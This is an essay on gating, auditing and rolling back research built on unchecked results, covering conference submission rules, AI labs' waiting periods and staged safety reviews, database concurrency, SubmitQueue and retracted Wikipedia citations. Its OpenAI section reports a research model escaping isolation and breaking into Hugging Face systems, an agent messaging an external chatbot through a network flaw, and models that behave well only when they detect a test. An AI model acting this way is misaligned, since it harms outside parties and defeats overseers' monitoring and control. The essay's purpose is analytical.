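If one of 5,000 results is audited each day, an isolated mistake will probably escape, since it has only about a 2 percent chance of being drawn in 100 days. But if an error has spread to 2 percent of all results, the chance that those 100 audits draw at least one affected result is 87 percent. Audits therefore tend to find the errors that have spread furthest, even if nobody predicted which results would be widely used. Each audit must go deep enough to reach the original mistake, which is why the theorems on check depth matter here.

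Because audited results are chosen at random, audits can also show roughly how common errors are. If 5 percent of results are wrong, a sample of 100 will usually include between one and nine wrong ones. Priority checking can't provide even this rough estimate, because the results it selects are not typical. Audits of results that have passed a gate can show how often errors get past it, provided the auditors use a more thorough or different check.

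The simplest rule is a fixed waiting period, in which nobody may use a result for a set number of days, whether or not anyone has checked it. With a 14-day wait, each round of research in the example takes 24 days, so a line of research completes only four rounds. Until day 56, the checkers reach every result in less than 14 days, so part of the wait is wasted. After that, the wait ends before results have been checked. The advantage of this rule is that outsiders can tell whether an organisation has kept it by comparing two dates.

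### Five papers and a video

The 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions and requires a video for each paper. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the rules were introduced because AI tools let people write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, and the organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules.

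They received more than that anyway. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, or about 17 for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. The number might have been higher still without the cap, but a limit per author can't stop growth that comes from new authors.

The video must last 20 to 30 minutes and show a human author explaining the main ideas. Watching all the videos would take the committee about 700 hours, or seven hours per member. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch them, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

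A video can expose authors who don't understand their own paper, but it is a much weaker test of whether the theorem is true, since an author can explain a false proof sincerely and well. Voevodsky did find his mistaken lemma while lecturing, but he was lecturing to a listener who checked every step. Written review has limits too. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires complete proofs, but the committee chooses how much to read beyond the abstract, the contents list and the first twelve pages, so it could easily miss a mistake on page 40.

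STOC's cap also doesn't stop people from using unchecked results. Authors must post each paper on arXiv before the deadline of 2 November, and the committee announces its decisions on 1 February. Anyone can build on the papers during those three months. The cap protects reviewers' time by limiting entry to STOC's own review queue, and the organisers call the policies experiments.

CVPR, a large computer vision conference, ties submissions more directly to its capacity to check them. Its *2027 Author Guidelines* allow up to 25 papers per author, but only one of those may have no author experienced enough to review. This rule limits growth in submissions from newcomers, which STOC's cap can't prevent. It could also keep out good work by people without experienced colleagues.

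### Fourteen days before a new model joins the research

AI companies use their newest models to help develop the next ones, so an undetected fault in one model could affect the research behind its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes laws that would slow this process and describes first steps that the company is taking voluntarily. In one of these, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei suggests that the legally required wait be 60 to 90 days at first.

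Two weeks is long enough to run many tests, including some that need a model to work alone for days, but too short to reveal problems that appear only after months of real use. The commitment also doesn't include a test that the model must pass before the 14 days end. How much the wait achieves will depend on what people do during it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. That step may matter more than the wait because it adds people who can do the checking.

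Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much waiting would slow AI development. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland considers generous.

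The same forecasts suggest that the effect of waiting depends greatly on which step has to wait. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, while its other research continues. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

Critics consider a 14-day wait far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines AI going through six more generations once it begins to improve itself rapidly. Six such waits would total only 12 weeks.

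### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's rule is closer to a true gate. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes what the reviews involve. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests whether it tries to bypass security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests replay records of earlier coding work to see how the new model would behave. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and automated attacks, and outside organisations test the most capable models. Reviewers also recheck the alerts that monitoring raised during staff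 use.

Each stage exposes the model to more people and systems than the last, so staff can find some faults in ordinary work before the public relies on the model. But staff use is already risky, because the model can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code at that stage, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test might pass the first review.

The reviews can't prevent harm that occurs during research, before the first review. In July 2026 a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September another agent sent a message to an external chatbot through a flaw in the network settings. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took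 another two and a half hours to stop the job. Most of the latency came after detection. A central control can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though someone still has to decide to give it.

OpenAI also wants checks during research. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration.

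### Condensing the research instead of sampling it

Bowkis and colleagues propose that an AI agent should periodically write a few new research outputs that capture what a large body of research has found, a process they call compactification. Reviewers who can't read everything could then read these outputs instead of choosing among the existing papers. To test the condensed version, a second agent reads only that version and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions earn a higher score, which developers could train agents to improve.

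In the worked example, the organisation produces 500 results every ten days and has time for 400 checks. If an agent condensed the 500 results into ten outputs, the checkers could spend as much effort on each output as they now spend on 40 results. They could also keep up with the research's overall claims, which becomes difficult when agents produce dozens of results a day. With fewer outputs to combine, they could more easily see which ones share an assumption.

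The score measures how faithfully the condensed version represents the original research, not whether that research is correct. If all 500 results rely on a faulty benchmark, a perfect condensation will lead the second agent to the same wrong conclusions and get a perfect score. The two agents may also share so much training that the second can fill in what the first left out, so a condensation could score well even if a human reader would learn little from it.

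Someone must still go back to the underlying work to find mistakes in it. The condensed outputs could show which results are most important and so deserve an audit. Bowkis and colleagues present compactification as an idea for future research and don't report a trial.

### What waiting costs

A gate delays every sound result in order to stop the few that are wrong. In the worked example, it holds back 19 sound results for every wrong one. Suppose that delaying a sound result by a day costs one day of a team's work, and that delaying a wrong one costs nothing. If e is the share of results that are wrong, D the number of working days lost when people build on a wrong result, and w the wait in days, a gate is worthwhile when

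e·D > (1 − e)·w

With e at 5 percent, a gate is worthwhile only if D is more than 19 times w. If a wrong result would spoil a single ten-day study, the wait must be shorter than about half a day. A 25-day wait makes sense only if building on a wrong result would waste more than 475 days of work, or nearly 48 such studies. Waiting wastes less time if teams have other useful work to do, but the general pattern remains. Gates suit quick checks, such as the automated scoring in Chen and colleagues' study, and results that very many people will use. For most other results, a long wait loses more time than it saves. If a decision could cause a catastrophe, D is so large that even a long wait is worthwhile if it allows a real check.

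Delay can also lead to deaths, which the formula leaves out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still argues for slower progress in AI capabilities, so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

Rivals may not wait for checks either. In the worked example, a competitor without a gate would complete ten rounds while the organisation with a full gate completed five. About 74 percent of even the competitor's newest results would be sound, and that might be enough to win, though the rest would be wrong. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, partly because a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

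Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Lifland, considering the same rivalry, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If the negotiations failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

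Even people who accept a rule can find ways around it. A team can call an unchecked finding a working assumption and build on it. Under STOC's rules, a prolific group can spread its papers across more authors. Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them was significant. Someone has to settle such arguments, and Lifland thinks disputes over when to block a model are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

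Lifland's group sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap limits building speed directly, and nobody has to decide what counts as a new result or whether it has passed a check. But it slows sound and unsound research alike, and it would also slow checks that need computing power unless they were exempt. An exemption would give companies a reason to describe ordinary research as checking.

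## Can work go ahead on unchecked results and be undone if they fail?

Most results are sound, so most of the time teams spend waiting for checks is wasted. A team can instead go ahead as if a result were right, record what relies on it, and roll back if a check later finds an error, which means withdrawing or redoing everything that depended on the wrong result. Computer scientists have built systems that work this way since the 1970s, and three of them show what rollback requires and what its drawbacks are.

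### Databases that check at the end

Suppose two programs each read a bank balance of £100 to add a deposit of £50. If both then write £150, one deposit is lost. Traditionally, a lock prevents this. The first program locks the balance, and the second has to wait until the first has finished.

Locks slow everyone down even when no two programs want the same record. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed doing without them. Each transaction (a series of steps that belong together, such as one deposit) goes through up to three phases:

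1. The program reads whatever it needs and makes its changes on private copies. The system records everything the program has read and everything it wants to change.
2. The system compares what the program read with what other transactions have changed in the meantime.
3. If nothing overlaps, the private copies replace the originals. If something does, the system discards the copies and the program starts again.

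In the example, the second deposit fails the comparison because the first has changed the balance. The program then tries again, reads £150 and correctly writes £200.

The drawback is that failed work must be repeated. A long transaction may fail again and again because shorter ones keep changing the data it has read, a problem called starvation. Kung and Robinson's remedy is to block all other transactions from making changes until the long one finishes, which amounts to locking the whole database. They recommend their method only where conflicts are rare. In one example, a large index with 10,000 pages at its lowest level, the chance that one insertion forces a simultaneous one to restart is below 0.0007.

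A failed transaction never causes others to fail, because other transactions can't read its private copies. Research teams usually publish before anyone has checked their work, so one failure can spread to many studies that depend on it. But teams could easily copy the second phase by checking, just before publishing, whether any result they relied on had been withdrawn since the study began. More than a third of the systematic reviews in Xu and colleagues' sample came out after a journal had retracted one of their trials, and this check could have caught many of those cases.

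### Programs that remember their reasons

A program can restart a deposit using only a list of what it has read. A program that draws long chains of conclusions also needs a way to identify which ones to give up when an assumption fails. Doyle described one in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) and published a fuller account in 1979. The program records a justification for each belief, which consists of the other beliefs that support it.

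When someone withdraws an assumption, the program follows the justifications forward and drops every belief that has lost its support. A belief with a second, independent justification stays, but two beliefs supported only by each other are both dropped. The program stops relying on a dropped belief without marking it as false.

A contradiction can also trigger the undoing. The program then follows the justifications backwards to find the assumptions that led to the contradiction. Without these records, it would have to undo its most recent choice first and work back from there. Suppose it makes ten choices with two options each, and finds only at the end that the first choice was impossible. It might try all 512 combinations of the other nine before changing the first. With the records, it can go straight to the first choice.

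Records like these would help when a failure is hard to trace, as with the earlier product that relied on ten results. If the records showed that only three of the ten could have caused the failure, people would need to test only those three.

The drawback is that the program must store and update a justification for every belief, most of which nobody will ever withdraw. A computer does this automatically, but a scientist would have to write down reasons that usually go unrecorded.

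### Testing changes on top of untested changes

When thousands of programmers at a large software company change the same code, two changes can each pass their tests alone but fail in combination. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem at Uber. The chance of a real conflict was 5 percent with two simultaneous changes to related parts of the code, and 40 percent with 16. During one week, the shared version of Uber's iPhone code passed its tests only 52 percent of the time, so programmers were often building on broken code.

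Testing one change at a time would prevent this, but it would be too slow. If 1,000 changes arrive in a day and each takes half an hour to test, the last one waits more than 20 days. Uber therefore built SubmitQueue, which tests later changes before the earlier ones have passed or failed.

Suppose changes A and B arrive in that order. SubmitQueue can test A alone and, at the same time, test A and B together. If A passes, the combined test determines whether B can join the shared code. If A fails, the combined test is useless, and SubmitQueue must test B without A. The system records which earlier changes must pass for each test to be valid, and it discards the test if any of them fails. Discarding a test wastes computation and adds a wait for a new test.

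Testing every combination of changes would take far too much computing power. Ten changes that might all conflict have 1,023 combinations, of which only ten turn out to be needed. SubmitQueue estimates how likely each change is to pass. If A has a 90 percent chance of passing, the test of A and B together has a 90 percent chance of being needed, and the test of B alone has a 10 percent chance. SubmitQueue runs the tests that are most likely to be needed and stops them if the odds change.

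Ananthanarayanan and colleagues replayed real changes to the iPhone code at various speeds and compared several strategies with an ideal system that knew every outcome in advance. When the system assumed that every change would pass, the median wait was about 7 to 10 times the ideal. With SubmitQueue's estimates, it was 1 to 3 times. Adding computers did not help the first strategy, because a single failure made every test behind it useless. If 5 percent of changes fail, an average of 19 pass before the next failure, and testing far beyond that point is mostly wasted. Research built on long chains of unchecked results would have the same problem.

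Even with good estimates, SubmitQueue was cancelling an estimated 40 to 65 percent of its tests before they finished, according to *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Uber then set a minimum probability for starting a test and improved the order in which the remaining tests ran. The number of tests fell by about 53 percent, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by 37 percent.

The newer version also lets a small change go ahead of a slow one. If the small change passes both with and without the slow one, its outcome doesn't depend on the slow one, so it doesn't have to wait. Researchers could do the same with a doubtful result. The team comparing prose and code could have run its comparison on both the filtered and the unfiltered text. If less code had been better on both, the conclusion would still have held after the test questions were discovered. But each doubtful input doubles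 the work, so three would require eight versions.

Uber's SubmitQueue keeps each change out of the shared code until it has passed, but lets testing continue in the meantime. Research could work the same way, with teams building on unchecked results but publishing only after those results had passed their checks.

### When going ahead pays

Suppose a result has a probability e of being wrong. Going ahead saves w days of waiting if the result is sound, and costs U days of undoing if it is wrong. On average, going ahead pays when

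(1 − e)·w > e·U

The left side is the expected value of the time saved, and the right side is the probability of an error times the loss from undoing the work. This reverses the earlier rule for gates and replaces the total damage with that loss.

At the database's conflict probability of 0.0007, going ahead saves time on average unless undoing the work takes more than about 1,400 times as long as the wait. If a result is as likely to be wrong as right, going ahead saves time only when undoing the work takes less time than the wait.

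Undoing a failed result takes more work as more studies depend on it. Suppose e is 5 percent and each dependent study takes 12 days to undo, two to trace the error and ten to repeat the work. Suppose also that only one team would be idle during the check. The other teams that build on the result could have worked on something else, so going ahead saves them no time. As in the earlier worst case, the result and each of its descendants gain one new dependent study every five days until someone catches the original error.

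| Days until the check | Expected days saved | Expected dependents by then | Expected days of undoing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | Go ahead |
| 10 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 3.8 | Go ahead |
| 15 | 14.3 | 19 | 11.5 | Go ahead |
| 20 | 19.0 | 54 | 32 | Wait |
| 25 | 23.8 | 147 | 88 | Wait |

The time saved by going ahead is proportional to the wait, while the number of dependents grows exponentially, so going ahead stops being worthwhile when the wait is longer than about 16 days. This limit might not apply if every team that built on the result would otherwise have been idle, because the time saved would then grow with the number of dependents too.

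Better records can change the answer back to yes. In Fu and Schneider's sample, only four of ten papers that supposedly depended on the faulty chemistry scripts really did. If the same were true here, six dependents in ten could stop after the two days of tracing, and the average time spent on each dependent would fall from 12 days to six. With a check after 20 days, the expected time spent undoing work would be 16 days instead of 32, and going ahead would be worthwhile again.

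Long chains of unchecked results, however, raise the chance of having to start again. If each result has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, a study that relies on 14 of them has a 51 percent chance of relying on at least one wrong result. A team that keeps having to restart because the results it relies on are wrong is like the starving transaction. Applying Kung and Robinson's remedy here would mean checking that team's inputs before anyone else's.

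### What research would need

For rollback to work in research, three things would have to happen routinely:

1. Each study records which claims, datasets and code it relies on, and in which version.
2. When a check exposes an error, software warns everyone whose work relies on the wrong result, directly or through other results.
3. Nobody puts an unchecked result to a use that can't be reversed.

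A list of references doesn't meet the first requirement, because it doesn't show which of the cited results the work depends on. For research done on computers, software could keep much of the record automatically. SubmitQueue gives each component of the code a fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the component's files and the fingerprints of everything it uses. Changing a file therefore changes the fingerprint of every component that relies on it.

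In the first example, removing the test questions would have changed the fingerprint of the filtered text, which would have marked the second team's comparison and the third team's recommendation for rerunning, even if nobody remembered who had used the filter. Automated research would be the easiest place to start, since agents do nearly all their work on a computer. But a fingerprint can't show that a team chose its question because of a sentence in someone else's paper. To record that link, the team would need something like Ma's proposed map of claims, evidence and assumptions.

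The warnings would also reach the branches that stay in use in the cumulative knowledge process because nobody traces them. But the warnings would have to be selective. For most of the ten papers in Fu and Schneider's sample, a warning would have been a false alarm, and people who get too many false alarms stop reading the warnings.

The third requirement also has a precedent in databases. In Kung and Robinson's method, programs read freely, but an answer to a user must pass the same comparison as a change to the data, because the system can restart a program but can't take back an answer the user has already seen. Similarly, a team might use an unchecked result to choose its next experiment but not to treat a patient.

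### What happens on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has better conditions for rollback than most of science. Its references often include a standard identifier for the cited paper, the site keeps every earlier version of each article, and almost anyone can fix an error. Correcting an article is also much easier than repeating a study.

Even so, repairs take years. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,181 cases in which an English Wikipedia article cited a retracted paper. In 845 of them, the article needed repair. Editors had added 608 of these citations before the retraction and 237 afterwards without mentioning the retraction. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations and added a warning in the text beside 103, but the other 278 were still uncorrected.

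The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years. The count starts at the retraction, or when an editor added the citation if that came later, so it leaves out the years before the retraction. By subject, the median was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days in the health sciences and 2,720 days in the life sciences.

Automatic warnings seem to help. A program called RetractionBot marks retracted papers in an article's list of references. Editors corrected flagged citations at 2.34 times the rate of similar unflagged ones. The flags were not assigned at random, so they may not explain the whole difference. Shi and colleagues did not count the bot's own mark as a correction, because many readers never look at the references. Editors still had to decide whether to delete the claim, find a better source or add a warning to the text.

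The number of people who had edited an article made no clear difference to how fast its citations were corrected. Citations to papers that academics cited more often took longer to correct, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. This is a problem for rollback, because the papers that most people rely on need the fastest repair.

The 237 citations that editors added after a retraction are easier to prevent. Shi and colleagues suggest that the tool that fills in the details of a reference could check whether the paper has been retracted. This would repeat the database's comparison just as someone is about to rely on the source.

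### A shared record of checks

RetractionBot can warn only about papers that a journal has already retracted. Researchers find many problems earlier, while reading a paper or trying to use its code, but most of what they learn stays in private notes. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, October 2026) proposes turning these notes into a shared record. Each entry would identify the exact claim and version checked, the evidence, and any conflicts of interest. Contributors would give their judgement before seeing anyone else's, so that early opinions did not sway later ones.

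Entries would also show how deep a check went, on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 2 means checking one component, such as a step in a proof. Level 4 means running the supplied code, level 5 recreating the analysis from largely the same data, and level 6 testing the finding with new evidence. Level 7 means others have used the result successfully. For the contaminated filter, readers could have seen that someone had rerun the code but nobody had tried a new test. That would have helped them estimate e, the chance that the result was wrong.

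Zong and Zhang propose a score to direct reviewers to the most useful checks. It multiplies six factors, including the uncertainty about a claim, the consequences if it is true or false, and how little attention it has received, and divides the product by the cost of the check. If one claim has ten times the consequences of another and costs ten times as much to check, but they are otherwise alike, the two get the same priority. Zong and Zhang leave it to pilot projects to determine how to measure each factor and whether the score predicts which checks turn out to be useful.

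The proposed record would link a claim to later corrections, replications and retractions, but it includes no list of the later claims that rely on it, no automatic warnings to their authors and no bar on irreversible use of the claim. Adding that list would fit well with the rest of the design, because the number of results that rely on a claim is a natural measure of the consequences if it is wrong.

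### What rollback can't undo

A doctor can stop a treatment when the trial behind it turns out to be wrong, but can't reverse the treatment's effects on patients who have already had it. A perfect list of dependent papers would not have helped the women whom doctors treated before guidance on the caesarean device changed. For uses like these, U can't be measured in working days, and the only safe course is to check the result before using it.

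A company can withdraw a deployed AI model from its own servers, but it can't reverse the actions the model has taken or recall copies that people have downloaded. This lasting harm is especially serious when a safety assessment is mistaken, because alignment researchers often have no safe way to test whether they are right.

Errors are also hard to remove from a model that has trained on them. Deleting the contaminated text in the first example would not remove the test questions from a model already trained on it. The developers would usually have to retrain from a version saved before the error entered. If the model had also written code or produced training data for other projects, those projects would depend on the error too. Shi and colleagues warn that language models trained on Wikipedia may keep repeating a retracted finding even where the article mentions the retraction.

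Sometimes a wrong result leads people to stop working on something. If the filter had been good but an error had made it look useless, other teams would have dropped it. There would then be no later studies to redo, and the software would warn nobody when the error was found. The World Health Organization could resume the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial after *The Lancet*'s paper was discredited because the trial still existed and its organisers knew why they had stopped. A team that moved to another subject years ago may not remember why it did. Researchers could reduce this loss by recording which results led them to abandon a project, so that a later correction could reach them.

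Finally, people can't trace assumptions that nobody recorded. No author who used the chemistry scripts would have thought to list the order in which a computer sorts files among the study's assumptions. An automatic log could have recorded the operating system, but not the assumption behind all the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried, which was that the benchmarks measured the right thing. If an assumption like that fails, researchers have to work out for themselves which results depended on it.
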